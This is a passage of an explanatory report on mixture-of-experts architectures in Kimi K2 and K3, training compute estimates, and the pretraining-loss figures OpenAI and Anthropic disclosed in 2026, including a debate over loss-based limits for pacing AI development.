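A router that picks 2 of 8 experts, as in Mixtral, has 28 possible pairs. One that picks 8 of 256 has about 400 trillion possible combinations, so it can fit the choice of experts to each token much more closely. The experts can also be small. Each of K2's consists of three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. K2 has experts in 60 of its 61 layers, so they hold

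60 × 384 × 44 million ≈ 1.01 trillion parameters,

which is nearly the whole model. A token uses only

60 × 8 × 44 million ≈ 21 billion

of them. The other active parameters are mostly in the attention parts and the shared experts, which process every token.

codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains why shared experts help. Some processing is useful for almost any token. If only the routed experts could do it, many of them would have to learn the same thing separately, because a token cannot use an expert that the router did not choose. During training, this common work tends to settle in the shared experts, which leaves the others free to specialize. Nothing in the program enforces that division.

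Before building K2, Moonshot's researchers tested how many experts a model should have. They trained small models with different total numbers of routed experts. Each model used 8 routed experts and one shared expert per token, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same. The next table shows how much training compute each design needed to reach a loss of 1.5.

| Experts per layer | Total experts for each one used | Compute, relative to 384 experts |
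|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 128 | 16 | 1.39 |
| 256 | 32 | 1.15 |
| 384 | 48 | 1.00 |

Using 384 experts instead of 64 reduced the compute by 41%, and using 384 instead of 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3, reduced it by 13%. The loss kept falling with 512 experts, but the researchers chose 384 because more would have made the system more complicated to run. These experiments took roughly 10^20 to 10^21 operations each, and K2 took thousands of times more, so the saving at full size is an extrapolation.

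Moonshot's K2 has 64 attention heads per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. Heads are attention calculations that a transformer layer runs side by side. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but going from 64 to 128 raised the arithmetic needed to run the model on a 128,000-token input by 83%. Moonshot chose 64 because it expected people to use K2 for long tasks with many steps, where inputs of that length are common.

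### The MuonClip optimizer

A large training run can fail if the numbers inside the model grow out of control. The loss then jumps, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and lose days of work. Moonshot faced this risk because it wanted to use Muon, a recent optimizer that lets a model learn more from the same amount of text than the usual choice, AdamW. In Moonshot's tests, attention scores exploded more often with Muon.

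Each attention head computes a query for every token, representing the information the token needs, and a key, representing the information it can supply. The head multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, and the earlier tokens with the highest scores have the most influence. When Moonshot's researchers trained a model of 53 billion parameters with ordinary Muon, the largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable.

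Their solution, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each head after every training step. If that score, S, is above 100, the program multiplies the parameters that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

√(100 / S).

For a score of 400, this factor is 0.5. Halving both the queries and the keys divides their product by four, which brings the score back to 100. Few heads have the problem, so the correction applies only to those.

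K2's largest attention scores reached the limit of 100 early in training, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the steps without further adjustment. The loss never jumped suddenly during the run of 15.5 trillion tokens.

Moonshot also tried to get more out of its best training text, since good new text was becoming scarce. It had a language model rewrite passages in different styles and from different points of view, then checked that the meaning had not changed. To compare this with repeating the original text, it trained an early version of K2 in three ways and tested the results on short factual questions.

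| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The model saw the same facts about ten times in each case, so the improvement came from the varied wording. Moonshot rewrote each text in K2's large training collections at most twice.

### How Kimi K3 uses 896 experts

K3 goes further in the same direction, as the next table shows. Its figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and from codepointer.

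| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Share of routed experts used | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Share of all parameters used | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

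K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than K2 but a larger share of its parameters, because Moonshot enlarged the part of the model that is always active almost fivefold while the total grew less than threefold. Based on the dimensions in the model card, each expert has about 33 million parameters, so the 16 that a token uses in each of 92 layers have about 49 billion in total. The remaining 55 billion active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that process every token. Those parts had about 11 billion in K2.

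With so many experts, the main difficulty is moving data. The experts are spread over many chips, and each token has to travel to 16 of them and back in every layer. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), K3 reduces this traffic by compressing each token's internal representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expanding the result. This halves the size of each transfer, so the same connections can serve twice as many experts.

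Uneven demand for experts is another problem, because every chip has to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek-V3's router adds an adjustable bonus or penalty to each expert's score. If an expert gets too many tokens, training lowers its score by a fixed amount, however large the excess. With nearly a thousand experts, this correction tends to be either too slow or too strong.

K3 calculates the correction directly. Suppose an expert should process 300 tokens, but the router assigns it 450. For each of the 450, K3 calculates how far the token's score for this expert exceeds its score for the best alternative. It then lowers the expert's score just enough to redirect the 150 tokens with the smallest differences. It does this for all the experts at every step. Each correction affects the others, so the loads are not exactly even at first, but according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, they become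 even within a few steps.

### Attention over a million tokens

K3 can process up to a million tokens at once. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and stores a key and a value (the information to pass on) for each of them. Both the work and the memory grow with the length of the text. The keys and values share the chips' memory with the parameters, so a form of attention that uses less memory makes a very large model easier to run.

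In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head stores a single grid of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text is. A grid of 2 × 2 is enough to show how it works. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 5), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 7). The grid is then

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | 5 |
| Second row | 2 | 7 |

A query of (1, 0) reads the first row and returns the value (3, 5). If a later token has the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 4), adding that value to the first row would give (7, 9), which mixes old and new. Kimi Delta Attention first subtracts the value the grid already returns for that key and then writes the new one, so the row becomes (4, 4). Each row also fades at its own rate, which depends on the current token, so some information lasts for a whole document and some disappears after a few tokens.

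A grid of fixed size cannot hold a million tokens exactly. K3 therefore uses full attention with compressed keys and values in 24 of its 93 layers (every fourth layer and the last one). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that these layers need about 25 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens. If all 93 layers worked this way, they would need 3.9 times as much. Codepointer calculates that the grids add only about 0.23 gigabytes for each text the model is processing.

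DeepSeek-V4 approaches the same problem differently. Some of its layers merge the stored entries for neighbouring tokens and use only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the attention memory that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

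K3 also changes how layers pass on their results. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer sets how much weight to give the output of each earlier block. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency to this change.

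### How Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot AI claimed in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 had about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. According to Neurohive, this means that in Moonshot's measurements the K2 design needed about 2.5 times as many operations as the K3 design to reach the same loss on text held back from training.

The figure includes the effects of all the changes between the two models, in data and training method as well as architecture. If the gains multiply, the new connections between layers account for a factor of 1.25 and all the other changes together for a factor of 2. The ratio of total to active experts probably contributed little, since it rose only from 48 to 56 and K2's experiments showed the benefit shrinking at ratios that high.

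Moonshot retuned several settings for K3, such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per parameter, so comparing K3 with K2 is fair only if K2's settings were equally well chosen for K2. Moonshot's researchers avoided a similar problem when they compared two learning-rate schedules. They searched for the best settings separately for each, because shared settings would have favoured one of them.

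K3's 2.5-fold gain in pretraining efficiency is equivalent to using 2.5 times as much compute, which removes about 15% of the reducible loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula. That formula describes dense models, so the figure for K3 is only approximate. The gain is in pretraining compute, and doesn't imply that K3 is 2.5 times better at any task or 2.5 times cheaper to run. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so each token it produces takes more computation.

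### Training compute

The next table applies the usual formula to the models with known token counts. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 |
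| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 31 |

K2 uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but training it took nearly ten times the compute, because it trained on about 50 times as much text. PanGu-Σ, which had about as many total parameters as K2, took less than a hundredth of K2's compute to train.

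K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pretraining takes

6 × 104.2 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 operations,

or twice the compute of GPT-3's entire training. With as many tokens as K2, K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. With as many as V4-Pro, it would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4.

All the Chinese models in the table are overtrained, like Meta's Llama 3. K2 was trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter and V4-Flash on about 2,500. Tian and colleagues' formulas recommend 63 for a smaller mixture-of-experts model.

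*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot built by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. This doubled K2's training without increasing the model's size, and brought its total training compute to about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 19 times GPT-3's.

Size and compute don't explain all the differences between these models. K2 took slightly less compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, but it fixed 65.8% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for the March 2025 version of V3. Moonshot had trained K2 on many simulated tool-use tasks, which probably helped more on this test than the extra experts did.

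DeepSeek's two V4 models show more clearly what extra parameters add. The smaller one, V4-Flash, did worse than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks, but achieved similar results on reasoning tests when it was allowed to reason for longer. By September 2026, however, a new small DeepSeek model, tested before post-training, matched V4-Pro on factual knowledge and came close to it or beat it on several reasoning and programming tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes this partly to more varied training data.

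### The gap to the best closed models

DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that its best model was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Moonshot also conceded that K3 was weaker overall than the two best closed models of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table gives some results from K3's model card, in percent. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

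| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Expert questions, without tools (HLE) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
| Research-level problems (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
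| Long programming tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | – |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |

K3 matched the closed models on established tests such as GPQA, where all the scores are close to the maximum, but was clearly behind them on research-level problems. It came first in two of the nine programming tests on the model card.

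Some of these comparisons are uneven. On SWE-Marathon, 35% of the tasks triggered Claude Fable 5's usage restrictions and a weaker Anthropic model took over, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also ran many of the tests itself, using different software for different models.

Independent results were similar. According to codepointer, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its general index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7, and GLM-5.2, the next-highest open model, scored 51.1. K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites without knowing which models made them.

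The gap was wider in hacking. Neurohive cites a joint assessment by British and American government institutes in which K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the best closed models. K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks.

The leading closed models have since improved. In November 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on Artificial Analysis's index. Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis index on December 3.

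### Limited chips or a better design

American export rules restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, so the sparse designs may be a response to scarcity. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers by limiting how many of them a token's experts could be on, and dropped this limit only with V4. K3's compressed transfers also save bandwidth.

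Moonshot was short of compute as well. It ran some of K3's tests on Nvidia H20 chips, although the standard version of one test uses H100s. The H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has plenty of memory but does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, so it suits a model with many parameters but few active ones. After K3's launch, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

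But companies with many more chips have also built sparse models. Google developed them in 2020 and 2021 on its own hardware, GPT-4 reportedly had a mixture-of-experts design, and Meta used one for Llama 4 Behemoth. The reason may be that more experts give a lower loss for the same arithmetic per token, as Moonshot found in its experiments with K2. That helps a developer however many chips it owns. Very sparse models also have drawbacks for a company short of hardware. All of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters have to be in memory, and Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips with fast connections, because larger groups with such connections are more efficient.

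A shortage of chips better explains why the Chinese models were trained with so little compute. V4-Pro took less than half the compute estimated for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, and about 5% of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Moonshot tripled the number of active parameters in K3 while using a smaller share of the experts, which suggests what Chinese developers do when they have more compute. With unlimited chips, they would probably still have built sparse models, but with more active parameters.

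## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about pretraining in 2026

For several years, outsiders had to judge the pretraining of closed models from speed, price and test scores. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a language model after pretraining but before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

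The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models fell more steadily. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Neither company gave parameter counts.

### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI tested every model on the same small collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists four of the results. In the next table, the fourth column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token, and the last column shows what Pachocki associates with each level.

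| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

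Losses of 0.91 and 0.76 may look close, but loss is an average per token, so the difference multiplies over a passage. For 100 tokens of this code, the newer model gives the real text a probability about

e^(100 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3 million

times as high as GPT-4 does. Storing those 100 tokens takes about 131 bits with GPT-4's help and 110 with the newer model's.

These losses are not comparable with the 1.73 that Gwern quoted for GPT-3, because computer code is more repetitive than ordinary prose.

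Pachocki bases his argument for the importance of loss partly on OpenAI's own experience. Soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. But OpenAI was also improving its reasoning training in these years, so the lower loss may not be the only cause. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

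### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, yet the two base models had nearly the same loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026.

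Test results fit this account. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and continued since, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. OpenAI's models therefore improved fastest, relative to their earlier trend, while the company's pretraining loss was hardly changing.

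OpenAI may still have learned something new about pretraining in those years. Judging by its speed and price, GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4, and a smaller model that reaches the same loss with less computation is an improvement. A chart of loss against release date doesn't show such improvements. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of the date, but OpenAI did not publish those figures. He reads the existing chart as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. He is right about what pretraining can achieve, as GPT-4.5 had already shown, but OpenAI's main models did stay on a plateau for nearly three years.

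### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after their release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes data for 13 models, to which METR fitted two connected straight lines. In this fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

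The exact ratio depends heavily on how the first line treats the early models. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and February 2026, which is less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. So the loss seems to have dropped, paused for a long time except for GPT-4.5, and then dropped again, rather than declining slowly and steadily. METR later estimated that the loss fell four to ten times as fast in 2026 as before, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

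One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 seems to have come five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI therefore had enough time to fix the earlier problems, apply the accumulated research and then train larger models on chips it already had.

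gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. GPT-4.5 offers some support. Its loss shows that OpenAI could do better in early 2025 than its later main models did, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought those models back to a level the company had reached before. If catching up explains most of the change, the rapid fall may not last once OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas and chips.

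The 13 results may also come from fewer than 13 training runs. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes on LessWrong, thinks both companies probably continue training the same base model and release versions of it along the way. In that case, a series of falling losses may reflect the progress of one long run, and the release dates are weak evidence of when the company discovered better methods.

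Although OpenAI's loss improved faster in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index accelerated. METR had expected some connection, since it thinks a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. In a December 5 research note, summarized by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason longer before answering. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss stays the same.

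This could reconcile the two trends. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models would have improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning, and in 2026 more of the gain would have come from better base models. The indexes don't limit a model's output tokens, so they combine both kinds of progress and could rise at a steady rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

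### Anthropic's curve and the 10^26 limit

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so a lower loss at one would not mean that its models predict text better.

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These claims are compatible because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

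10^26 operations is about 320 times the training compute of GPT-3 and ten times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is between four and five times the estimate for GPT-4 and half the estimate for GPT-4.5. Some Claude models therefore advanced the frontier in 2026 with no more than 10^26 operations, a level that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also stayed under a year earlier.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, notes two further details. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used considerably less than the limit, and an Anthropic researcher, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. But Nesov points out in the same thread that the statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them. The largest, sold under the names Mythos and Fable, may have taken more, and so may Claude Opus 5.5.

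Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for the first training of its Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov lowered both the number of active parameters and the amount of text per parameter:

earlier guess: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

revised guess: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Together the two changes reduce the estimate to a quarter. They also show that it is hard to infer a model's size from its training compute alone. If a model has N active parameters and r training tokens for each, its training compute is 6 × r × N², so the largest possible N is the square root of 10^26 / (6r). The next table gives this maximum for several values of r.

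| Tokens per active parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Most active parameters for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 910 billion |
| 60 | Nesov's revised guess | 530 billion |
| 120 | Nesov's earlier guess | 370 billion |
| 475 | Kimi K2 | 190 billion |
| 2,500 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 billion |

Post-training takes up part of the 10^26, so the real maximums are somewhat lower. The limit does not restrict the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, and a low loss does not prove that a model is large. Any parameter count given for a Claude or recent GPT model is still an estimate.

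Outsiders also have little evidence to check the claim about algorithmic progress. METR visited Anthropic in October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even the evidence METR saw in private often had several plausible interpretations.

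The cause of Anthropic's faster progress on benchmarks since late 2025 is therefore open to dispute. Many people attribute it to coding agents, which help the company's staff develop new models. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI. The speed of each company's progress roughly doubled once, at different times, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they were not yet good enough.

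### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. The new one has about twice the vocabulary. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of

0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.96.

Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer. If it didn't, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, which might hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The change could not explain the fall since GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the opposite direction.

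The test text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a few unusual files could greatly affect the average. But every model predicts the same files, so much of that effect should cancel out when comparing models. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible.

Ord also objected to measuring loss on computer code. Developers have been training their models on more code, which would lower the loss on code even if the models were no better at predicting anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined a related question using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' loss on nine collections of web text, code and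 other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and all three predicted benchmark scores about equally well.

This partly answers Ord. It suggests that code is a reasonable test text for comparing models in general, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's base models, whose training text may have changed more than the open models' did.

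Pachocki points out that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The same reduction takes more compute when less reducible loss is left. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the reducible loss, which takes about 13 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the lowest possible loss were 0.70, the same reduction would remove 71% and take about a thousand times the compute. These multiples are only illustrations, but they show why a straight line on OpenAI's chart need not mean steady progress.

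The largest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by ECI and other tests, but barely changed loss. Pachocki concedes that the same is true of step-by-step reasoning. KIberblick also cites a January 2026 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers found that lower perplexity does not always indicate a better model.

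### Limits based on loss

Both companies published their curves as part of a discussion about slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to control the pace together, which raised the question of how to measure it. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would agree not to train past a limit until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring its models, such as a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning. The next limit would then apply. Pachocki considers this urgent because he thinks a sudden run of results like the one in mathematics could also happen in AI research.

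Loss has some advantages for this purpose. Models soon reach the maximum score on most benchmarks, while OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years. A limit on loss would also cover better algorithms, whereas a limit on compute covers only larger training runs. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because frontier models turned out to need less compute than the agreements' drafters had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient (both numbers are guesses), another developer with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

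Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using loss as the only limit. A developer at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the loss would barely change.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. A formula using only a base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 open models. Between two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Therefore

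6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

of the usual progress took place without any reduction in loss, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. A limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress if closed models behave in the same way. The effect could easily be smaller, because developers who could no longer gain from pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov does not regard this as a decisive objection, since half the current speed might be an improvement, or even about right.

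A developer could also make its model look less capable than it is by raising the model's loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some of the test text, so its loss is infinite, although it may be extremely capable in every other way. A subtler version might be hard for an inspector to detect.

Limits would be easier to enforce if every developer measured loss per byte, rather than per token, on the same test text, but that text might suit one company's training data better than another's. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that developers can start without comparable numbers, because the first thing to watch is how quickly each company's own loss is falling. Ajeya Cotra of METR likewise called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on.

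## How fast parameters, data and training compute have grown since GPT-3

Kimi K3 has about 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses 40% fewer for each token. Training text has grown about a hundredfold, and the largest known training run used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Parameters have grown more slowly than text or compute, but the exact rate depends heavily on which early model is used as the starting point.

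### The record from 2020 to 2026

In the next table, "est." marks figures that outsiders calculated, inferred or reported without the developer's confirmation. The developers disclosed the rest. Most compute estimates come from the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A dash means no usable figure exists.

| Date | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute |
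|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Jan 2021 | Switch-C | 1,571 | 1.5 est. | 0.52 est. | 5 × 10^21 est. |
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | 207 | 207 | 0.04 | 5.0 × 10^22 est. |
| Jun 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1,750 | – | – | – |
| Oct 2021 | M6-10T | 10,000 | – | – | under 5.5 × 10^22 est. |
| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 530 | 0.27 est. | 8.6 × 10^23 est. |
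| Dec 2021 | GLaM | 1,200 | 96.6 | 0.6 | 3.5 × 10^23 est. |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | 540 | 540 | 0.78 | 2.5 × 10^24 est. |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,800 est. | 280 est. | 13 est. | 2.2 × 10^25 est. |
| Mar 2023 | PanGu-Σ | 1,085 | 13 est. | 0.33 | 2.6 × 10^22 est. |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 est. | – | – | – |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
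| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 est. |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | – | – | 2 × 10^26 est. |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2,000 | 288 | 30 est. | 5.2 × 10^25 est. |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | – | – | – | 5 × 10^26 est. |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 est. |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 est. |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104 | – | 1 to 2 × 10^25 est. |
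| 2026 | Most Claude models | – | – | – | under 10^26 |

Epoch AI made the estimates for Behemoth and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The range for Kimi K3 is based on the assumption that Moonshot used at least as many training tokens as it did for K2, and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Epoch AI's own compute figures are more than 15 times as high as the table's for two of the sparse models, Switch (8.2 × 10^22 operations) and PanGu-Σ (4.7 × 10^23). To reach Epoch AI's figure for PanGu-Σ, Huawei's 512 chips would have had to run at about 41% of their maximum speed for all 100 days, although the system spent much of its time moving data to and from the host computers. The table's lower figure follows from Huawei's description of the model and its token count, so it is probably closer to the number of operations training required.

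### Growth in parameters

From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew by a factor of 2,780 / 175 ≈ 15.9 in 6.13 years. The yearly factor is

15.9^(1/6.13) ≈ 1.57,

or growth of 57% a year. The next table repeats the calculation from other starting points. Every row ends with Kimi K3.

| Starting model | Total parameters | Change per year | Active parameters | Change per year |
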